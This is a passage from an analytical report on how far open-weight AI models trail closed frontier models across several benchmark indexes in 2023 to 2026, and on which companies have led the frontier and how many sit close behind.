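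Other records give different times for all three eras. In Epoch's data, open models took 14 months to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the stronger model apparently took less time to match than the weaker one. For the second era, Raschka's index gives DeepSeek-R1 a lag of 130 days at its release on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview and o1-mini exactly 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024, so on this index an open model matched the first reasoning models in 4.3 months, half the time in the table. For the third era, Opus 4.5 was below the frontier on Epoch's May 2026 scores, level with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The first open model to pass GPT-5 was Kimi K2.6, eight months after GPT-5's release.

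These choices would give 14 months, then about four, then about eight. That sequence mixes two indexes and is no better as a trend than the original. But if equally reasonable choices can turn a halving into a doubling, the halving is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

A model can match the first model of an era and still be behind the frontier. When the updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had already released o3, which scored five points higher on the ECI.

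One objection to the halving claim fails. American companies now test their models at length before release, which might make open models look closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays aren't new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, while the delay between Claude Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5 was at most about 114 days. If those two cases are typical, counting from the end of training would lengthen the early catch-up times more than the recent ones.

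Records that use a single index throughout disagree about the recent trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) identifies 23 open models that beat every earlier open model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Their lag at release peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 that June. This record applies the 2026 version of the index to every model, and its tests are so hard that the 2023 models are bunched near the bottom in a partly random order. On Epoch's October 2025 scores, DeepSeek-V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its lag was only three and a half months. Part of the steep fall since December 2024 may therefore be an artefact of the high 9.8-month figure.

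*How far do open weights trail the frontier?*, a short post from June 2026, redrew a chart of this kind using the ECI, and the recent collapse did not appear. The trends scaling01 fitted in July also differ by index. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since about the autumn of 2025. On the ECI, Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and at least 18.1 for Anthropic, which does not look like a general catch-up.

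In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extrapolated the shrinking lags on the Artificial Analysis index in a straight line to zero. Raschka published on that date and reported a lag of 93 days. His release-day figures show no clear trend either, and open models were about as close in the summer of 2024 as they are now. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in 2026 and K3.1 Pro 64 days that November.

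### Reconciling the records

| Record | Comparison and period | What the figure measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed, 2023 to 2025 | Average over ECI levels, ties count | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed, January to May 2026 | Average over days, ties count | 4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same | Average over days, ties do not count | 6 |
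| Epoch AI, countries | China and US, 2023 to 2025 | Average over days, one-point tolerance | 7 |
| yaroslavvb | Open and closed, to June 2026 | Lag on release day | 2.2 to 9.8 |
| Raschka | Open and closed, 2024 to 2026 | Lag on release day, selected models | 2 to 6 |

Release-day lags are shorter than daily averages because the lag is at its smallest on those days, and a generous rule on ties shortens it by about two more months. Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the tests used. On particular skills, the lag is often longer than Raschka's general figure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from October 2026 in which the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, published in September, open models were about seven months behind.

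In 2026, the best open model is usually two to five months behind the frontier at release. On an average day it is around half a year behind on a broad set of tests, not counting ties. The leading Chinese companies are therefore near-peers on the more favourable indexes and borderline on the others. There is little evidence outside particular tests that they have caught up.

Most of these records can be used to estimate either the open-closed gap or the US-China gap. Epoch AI notes that the two gaps are similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. This overlap is recent. In the summer of 2024, the best open model was Meta's, so open models were closer to the frontier than Chinese models were. The overlap is also incomplete, because some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

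The US-China gap measures which states have capable developers, while the open-closed gap measures what everyone else can obtain. If Moonshot and the other Chinese companies had not released their recent weights, the US-China gap on 3 December would have been the same, but the best model that a third country or a small company could download would probably have been Ergo, and the open-closed lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. Much of the case for a world with many capable actors therefore depends on the release policy of a few Chinese companies, which they could change at any time.

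### Frontier performance on consumer hardware

An open model adds to the number of independent actors only if those actors can run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card trail the best models of any kind. Such a card, for example Nvidia's RTX 5090, costs under $2,500. Comparing the two trends, Epoch found an average lag of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in Arena's votes.

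Epoch AI assumed that users compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter, so a model with roughly 40 billion parameters fits on the RTX 5090. The estimate allows for fairly short texts. Reasoning models often write much longer ones, which leaves less memory for the model. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

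The lag seems to have been similar in the spring of 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that the best open model able to run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, released on 22 April 2026, scored 46 and needs only about 15 gigabytes when compressed, so it also fits on a gaming card. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 48 on the same version of the index, so the frontier had passed Qwen's level at least five months before Qwen's release. The lag is somewhat longer for the compressed version, because Artificial Analysis tests the uncompressed model and compression typically lowers the score by one to three points.

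At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 60 and the two best open models at 54, compared with Qwen's 46. Kimi K3, one of the open models closest to the frontier, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it about 70 times too large for Epoch's gaming card. Anyone may download it, but running it at a useful speed requires owning or renting server hardware.

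## What tests with unpublished questions show

Most of the benchmarks behind these records are public, so a developer can download the questions and usually the answers. A developer can therefore raise a model's score without making the model better at much else. Sometimes this happens by accident, because people discuss the questions online and the developer fails to filter those pages out of the training data. A developer can also write practice tasks that closely resemble the test, or keep adjusting a model until its score goes up, and then publish only the good results when announcing the model.

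If the questions are secret, a model cannot have memorised the answers, and its developer will find it harder to use the score as a target. But developers who know a test's format can still practise on the same kind of task. Testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, whereas an evaluator can run an open-weight model on its own machines without the model's developer seeing the questions. Questions leaked to developers in this way would help closed models, so a private test can exaggerate how far behind open models are.

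### Public and private benchmarks compared

An analysis of nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, including FrontierMath and METR's tasks, was posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. It estimated that open models lag closed ones by 8 to 10 months on the private tests and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. These estimates rest on about 110 measurements, each the number of months between the first closed model to reach a given score on a benchmark and the first open model to reach it. The scores used were usually five percentage points apart. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

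These lags are longer than most release-day lags, partly because of the counting rule. When an open model passes several thresholds at once, each one counts, including those that closed models passed long before. Kimi K2.5 contributed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, although it was closer to the frontier than that. But the rule is the same for public and private tests, so it does not explain why one lag is nearly twice the other.

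Tuning by open developers would explain the longer lag on private benchmarks, but three other factors would lengthen it even without tuning. The three reasoning benchmarks showed the longest lag, and all three are private, so it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject. To protect their questions, evaluators often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a subtle fault in the host's set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to FrontierMath problems.

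The LessWrong analysis suggests, by contrast, that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers also train on the kinds of task found in private tests, though less intensively, and because the big closed developers learn more from business customers. The analysis describes this as speculation, and the 17 benchmarks can't confirm it or rule it out.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

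In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a simple form of item response theory to combine the results. This method lets tasks differ in difficulty but assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every task.

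On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The ratio between GPT-5.5's odds and DeepSeek's is therefore

$$3^{(1260-800)/200}=3^{2.3}\approx 12.5$$

GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and about 75% of the time on one that DeepSeek solves 20% of the time. The factor of three is rounded. CAISI's later reports give the scale as a factor of ten for every 400 points, which makes the ratio about 14.

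Whole benchmarks show smaller differences. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%, an odds ratio of about 4.5. The differences are smaller partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, including some that both models nearly always solve and some that neither solves.

Other estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag are much shorter. Using the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb estimated that it was 2.2 months behind at release. CAISI interprets DeepSeek's published results as placing the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months.

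Unpublished questions explain only part of the difference between a two-month gap and an eight-month one, because only two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were unpublished. They were PortBench, which CAISI built, and a version of ARC-AGI-2 that its owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, calls semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. DeepSeek was also far behind on a public cybersecurity test that it had left out of its own report. DeepSeek did not choose any of these three tests. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

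The estimated lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. Each domain counts equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine, carries as much weight as three mathematics tests combined. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but lost to it by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2. An estimate based mainly on mathematics and science would have been nearer to two months than eight.

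| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Unpublished | 44% | 42% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46% | – | – | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 75% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 99% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

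DeepSeek is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench, the public software test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, the unpublished one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shows the same pattern and is within three points of DeepSeek on both, so the results are not clear evidence that DeepSeek tuned its model to SWE-Bench. If DeepSeek had done so much more than OpenAI, it should have beaten GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench and lost to it on PortBench. A simpler explanation is that SWE-Bench no longer separates good models, which makes trailing models look close to the leaders.

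Outsiders cannot check the unpublished part of this evidence. They cannot see the PortBench tasks, so they cannot tell whether the tasks happen to suit American models or whether the grading is fair. CAISI also belongs to a government that has a stake in the answer. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August to ask about CAISI's lack of permanent leadership and why it had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His complaints are about the institution rather than its capability scores, but they may make its private results harder to trust. In CAISI's favour, it ran DeepSeek's model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out set-up errors. ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks come from an independent foundation, also shows a wide gap.

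### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used much the same method for the next leading open model. It judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That gap is two months shorter than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but the two gaps are not directly comparable because CAISI had changed its tests. The new set no longer included abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done badly, and only one of its nine tests, PortBench, was unpublished.

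GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek on PortBench. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. Even Opus 4.6, from February, scored well above GLM-5.2. The results of this unpublished test conflict with Z.ai's description, but one benchmark with a margin of error of several points is limited evidence about coding ability as a whole.

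Small choices by the evaluator can also change a score. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions for formatting answers to mathematics problems, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have reported a longer lag for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

Kimi K3's results on private tests varied widely by subject. Despite its weak score on FrontierMath, it came second on AA-Briefcase, in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and similar work from thousands of input files. Artificial Analysis, which keeps the entire dataset private, rated K3 at 1,543, just below Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and far above Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,347. Fable 5 was released five weeks before K3, so the lag on this test was five weeks.

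K3's predecessor, K2.6, had scored 816 on the same test. K3 needed almost an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, but its result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese models do well only on questions their developers have seen. K3 seems strong at office work and weak at research mathematics, and a private test in either field will show that.

### Cybersecurity and visual reasoning

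Cybersecurity has more independent measurements than any other field. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of the newer range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In long simulated exercises, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps without help, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few long exercises. The longer lag may still be the better guide to unsupervised work, though AISI could not tell whether the models got stuck because they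 lacked security knowledge or persistence. AISI also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

CAISI's separate cybersecurity score gave GLM-5.2 a lag of four months, similar to the lag on AISI's short tasks. The two institutes assessed K3 together, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. The assessment does not estimate a lag in months, and K3's overall cybersecurity score is based on a single public benchmark of 41 tasks.

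A third group, Lyptus Research, measured time horizons on 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that the group found open models about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Since 2024, the frontier's time horizon on these tasks has also doubled every 5.7 months, so the open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

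When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, estimates of its lag depended heavily on who chose the test. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), it reportedly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one public benchmark, which would mean no lag, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, likened its abilities to those of Claude Mythos Preview, announced a little over four months before GLM-5.3's launch, though a model can do the same kind of work without doing it equally well. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is the most useful of the three figures, because it draws on several tests and Epoch is neither a competitor nor the developer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind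 on cyber*, took it from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built for cybersecurity.

These lags are based on what the models can do, which is sometimes more than customers can get them to do. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. The public versions refuse or block some of the same requests, while anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The practical lag may therefore be shorter than the measured one for a person with bad intentions.

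The open models were also cheaper to run in AISI's comparison. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at advertised prices. CAISI found a much smaller gap when it compared DeepSeek with a small American model, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

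The best score on Epoch AI's visual reasoning test, which uses 60 photographs of three pieces of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If that rise was steady, the score increased by about 36 percentage points in seven months, the length of the lag in visual reasoning, so a lag of ordinary length could mean a very large difference in what the models could do.

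### How much longer the lag becomes

The table below compares two lags for each model, so that differences between models are not mistaken for an effect of the test. The first lag is from the Artificial Analysis index, and the second is from a test that is at least partly private.

| Model | Lag on the index, in months | Partly or wholly private test | Lag on that test, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
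| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | CAISI, five domains | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | CAISI, four domains | About 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | AA-Briefcase | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The second lag is almost six months longer for DeepSeek and two and a half months longer for GLM-5.2, but no longer for K3. Against broader measures, the difference is typically two to four months. The LessWrong analysis found a difference of about four months between its private and public tests. CAISI's estimate of six to eight months is about two months longer than the four to six months that Epoch AI's index gave for early 2026, depending on how ties are treated. Secrecy explains only part of these differences, because the less public tests are also newer, harder and chosen by someone other than the developer.

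The difference varies too much to use as a fixed correction, and its trend is unclear. AISI's figures for cybersecurity fell between 2025 and July 2026, and CAISI's overall figure fell between May and July, though on a different set of tests. The LessWrong analysis found lags growing on both public and private tests. Barry's October figure of six to seven months suggests that the cybersecurity gap had at least stopped narrowing, but he used a different scale from AISI's.

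This modestly weakens the first premise of the optimistic argument. Followers that are six to eight months behind on independent tests are still contenders, but they are near-peers only if the term is used loosely.

The uncertainty is greatest for the newest models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported in October that K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and Raschka estimated its lag at about two months when its weights were released. The true lag would be about two months if its results on private tests resemble K3's on office work, but closer to eight if they resemble DeepSeek V4 Pro's on CAISI's private tests.

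## Which companies have led since 2023 and how many are close

The first premise of the optimistic argument depends on the number of separate developers near the front and on whether the same company always leads. We cannot infer that number from the lag between open and closed models or between China and the United States.

### The sequence of leaders

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that GPT-4 had led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for far longer than any model since. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and it led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by about one point. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

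The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times. The leading model did change 17 times, but in seven of those cases one OpenAI model overtook another, so the lead changed companies less often. The table groups consecutive leading models by company, using release dates and the May 2026 scores from Epoch AI.

| Company | Leading models | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
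|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
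| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 11 December 2025 | 70 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 96 (to 9 June) |

Between the end of GPT-4's lead and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led for 78% of the days, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 7%. No other company led. The lead rotated among companies much less than the seven-week median suggests. On Epoch's scores, no four-week period in autumn 2025 had more than two changes at the top, fewer than the four Naam counted in four weeks of late 2025.

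### Small steps and wide intervals

In the most recent part of the series, each leader scores only slightly higher than the one before. These are again the May scores, with Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for each.

| Model | Released | Score | Interval | Step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 | 3.5 |
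| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9 to 161.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.3 | 152.4 to 163.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.1 to 164.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1 to 165.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 | 1.6 |

Every interval is at least ten points wide, and the largest step is 3.5 points. These intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor test for a tie. The intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro also overlap, even though those two models are more than nine points apart, which by Epoch's rule of thumb is nearly two doublings of the length of task a model can handle.

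The models share much of their error because Epoch estimates all the scores in one fit. If a benchmark is harder than the fit assumed, every model that took it should move up, and the gaps between them will barely change. The intervals seem to reflect this, since they all extend about three points below the score and about eight above it. Even GPT-5 has a wide interval, although Epoch defined its score as 150.

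For two models whose scores have standard errors $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sigma_{A-B}=\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. Suppose both standard errors are 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 5 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's 3.5-point improvement on GPT-5 could easily be noise. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, and the same improvement is more than twice that. GPT-5.2's advantage of 0.3 points over Gemini 3 Pro is a coin toss either way.

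Because the intervals don't determine $\rho$, a better test is the repeated refitting that Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models. Epoch says several of the leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

Some of the error in the scores is specific to individual models, which is why Gemini 3.1 Pro could fall behind GPT-5.3 Codex when Epoch updated them. On the updated scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro never led, which removes one of Google's three periods in the lead.

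### June to December 2026

In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on the ECI, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. It was Anthropic's first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later scores put OpenAI's model ahead, 161.3 to 161.0, so it is unclear which company led in early summer.

Artificial Analysis published several rankings over the following months. It changed its Intelligence Index during that time, so the scores in the table below can be compared within a row but not between rows.

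| Date | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's best | Best of any other company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 57 (Moonshot's Kimi K3) |
| 9 September | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 53 (GPT-6 Astra) | 48 (Meta's Muse Spark 1.3) |
| 27 October | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 57 (GPT-6 Astra) | 50 (Google's Gemini 4 Argon) |
| 17 November | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 60 (Google's Gemini 4 Carbon) |

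The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). For September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the tie at the top, and its notes on version 4.3 of the index gave Meta's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the October ranking with version 5. The November row combines Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

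Anthropic was first or joint first on all four dates. It also led at some point between the first two dates, when its Claude Opus 5 scored 61, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic mostly kept its lead on this index in the second half of 2026, even as the leading model kept changing.

Different tests rank different models first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in late November. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields in which they expect frontier models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They describe Astra as bad at software engineering despite its overall win, and Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Rankings had also differed in February, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day. The Decoder's *Claude Opus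 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* named Anthropic's model the leader before Artificial Analysis had finished testing OpenAI's. On the ECI, OpenAI's model was ahead by 0.6 points.

### Counting near-peers

Here, a company counts as within three months of the frontier if its best released model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had released three months earlier. The six-month cut-off works the same way. The table applies both cut-offs to Epoch's scores on 28 May 2026.

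| Company | Best scored model | Score | Months since the frontier passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.7 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Grok 4.20 | 154.3 | 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 | 7.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.7 |

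Two companies were within three months of the leader, and five were within six months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had no score yet, but Epoch later gave it 149.7, close to the score of Z.ai's model.

Anthropic missed the three-month cut-off by nine days, and Moonshot missed the six-month cut-off by ten. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May itself, too late to be included in these scores. Epoch later scored it above GPT-5.4 Pro, which would reduce Anthropic's lag to just over a month and raise the three-month count to three. Counts like these have a margin of error of at least one company.

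By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three months of the lead. Each had a model that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index than GPT-6 Astra, which had shared first place on 9 September. Moonshot, Amazon and Meta bring the number within six months to six, though this count is harder to establish because the evidence comes from different scales. On the Progress Index that Raschka used, Moonshot was 93 days behind on 3 December, two days outside the three-month cut-off, and Amazon was 177 days behind. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, which was stronger than anything released before June. SpaceXAI may be a seventh. Its Grok 4.6 scored 67% on a test of business workflows, against 69% for GPT-6 Astra, but a single test is not enough to place it.

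In July, Artificial Analysis reported that the number of companies with a model above 50 on its index had risen from two to six in six weeks, as Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Z.ai and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The count depends heavily on the threshold. Three of the six scored between 51 and 54, so a threshold of 55 would have left only three companies. Google, which has led the ECI more than once, was not among the six.

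### Rotation or a narrow top

The lead seems to have narrowed to two or three companies, with more crowding in behind them, rather than rotated among several. Only three companies have led the ECI since 2023, and one of them led for most of that time. Artificial Analysis likewise finds that one or two companies at a time held the frontier of its index for most of the period since late 2022. It called the summer of 2026 unusual because more companies shared the frontier, but in October Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models. The best open-weight model then trailed by 12 points, up from 3 in July. Part of that change is due to a new version of the index, 60% of which rests on private questions or answers, so the field may have spread out less than these figures indicate.

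Third place has changed much more often, with Moonshot, Meta and Google each holding it within four months. A company with enough money can also recover quickly, so a poor current model doesn't mean it will stay behind. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model on Epoch's May scores was Llama 4 Maverick, at a level the frontier had passed almost 19 months earlier. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, and its lag fell to two months.

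Most of the companies behind the leaders are Chinese. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China dozens of companies build competitive models. Besides DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, he lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax. Newcomers include the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026. By the end of the month it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Gul suggests that China may never produce one company that beats the American leaders at everything, and that different companies will instead win in different fields, as ByteDance has in video.

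"Competitive" covers a wide range, though. A high position on OpenRouter shows that many customers use a model, perhaps because it is cheap, but is weak evidence of how close the model is to the frontier. On Epoch's scores, no Chinese company was within six months of the frontier in May, and as of December only Moonshot clearly is. Gul's account does show that China's position does not depend on any one firm. On Epoch's scores from early summer, the best models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek were within three and a half points of one another, so China's lag would have grown very little if any one of them had shut down.

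### Why leads are short

Leads have become short partly because companies release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between releases from OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 213 days in 2022–2024 to 120 days in the era of the first reasoning models and 51 days since then. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, the frontier rises 8 points in 213 days and 2 points in 51. Smaller, more frequent releases would shorten leads even if companies had not become closer in capability, though The Decoder may be right that the short leads are a sign of fiercer competition.

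Staggered releases can make the public lead rotate between companies even when one is always ahead. Suppose company A is always six weeks ahead of company B, each releases a model every four months, and B's releases fall halfway between A's. Two months after each of A's releases, B publishes a model that is about two weeks of progress better than A's last one. B then holds the top public score until A's next release, so it leads publicly half the time.

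When the lead passes between companies that build on each other's work, it shows that methods spread, as in the catch-up cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe. OpenAI's rivals had a head start on reasoning models because OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, who was known for related research. By mid-2024, every major developer was publishing research on letting models think for longer. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini that September, and Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro a little over six months later.

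Staff who change companies also bring methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Meta recruited researchers from several rivals in the year before Muse Spark. This supports the first premise, because it makes methods hard to keep secret for long. But it also makes the companies less independent than one might expect from their number. If they all learn the same techniques from the same few hundred people, they may also share blind spots, and their safeguards could then fail together, as Amodei worries.

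### Rotation within one country

Every company that has led the ECI since GPT-4 is American. Three companies with similar models are a real obstacle to the head of one using its AI to seize power, even if all three are in the same country. They are much less of an obstacle to one state dominating the others, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are subject to the same courts, export rules and security agencies. In an emergency, the US government could order all three to stop selling abroad or to pool their work.

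Turnover among a country's leading companies may even make its lead safer. When OpenAI fell behind in the second half of 2026, Anthropic took its place and kept the United States in front. To put China ahead, a Chinese company has to pass all the American leaders at once. Gul points out that China also has no single point of failure, which protects it from falling out of the race. Having several strong companies in each country favours a world with two powers, rather than the many independent actors that the optimistic argument describes. No company in either six-month count is from a third country.

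A Chinese company taking first place would be much stronger evidence for a multipolar world than OpenAI and Anthropic trading the lead again. A Chinese company came closest on a broad index in July, when Kimi K3 ranked third, but K3 was further behind on the ECI.

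## What experiments and case reports show about distillation

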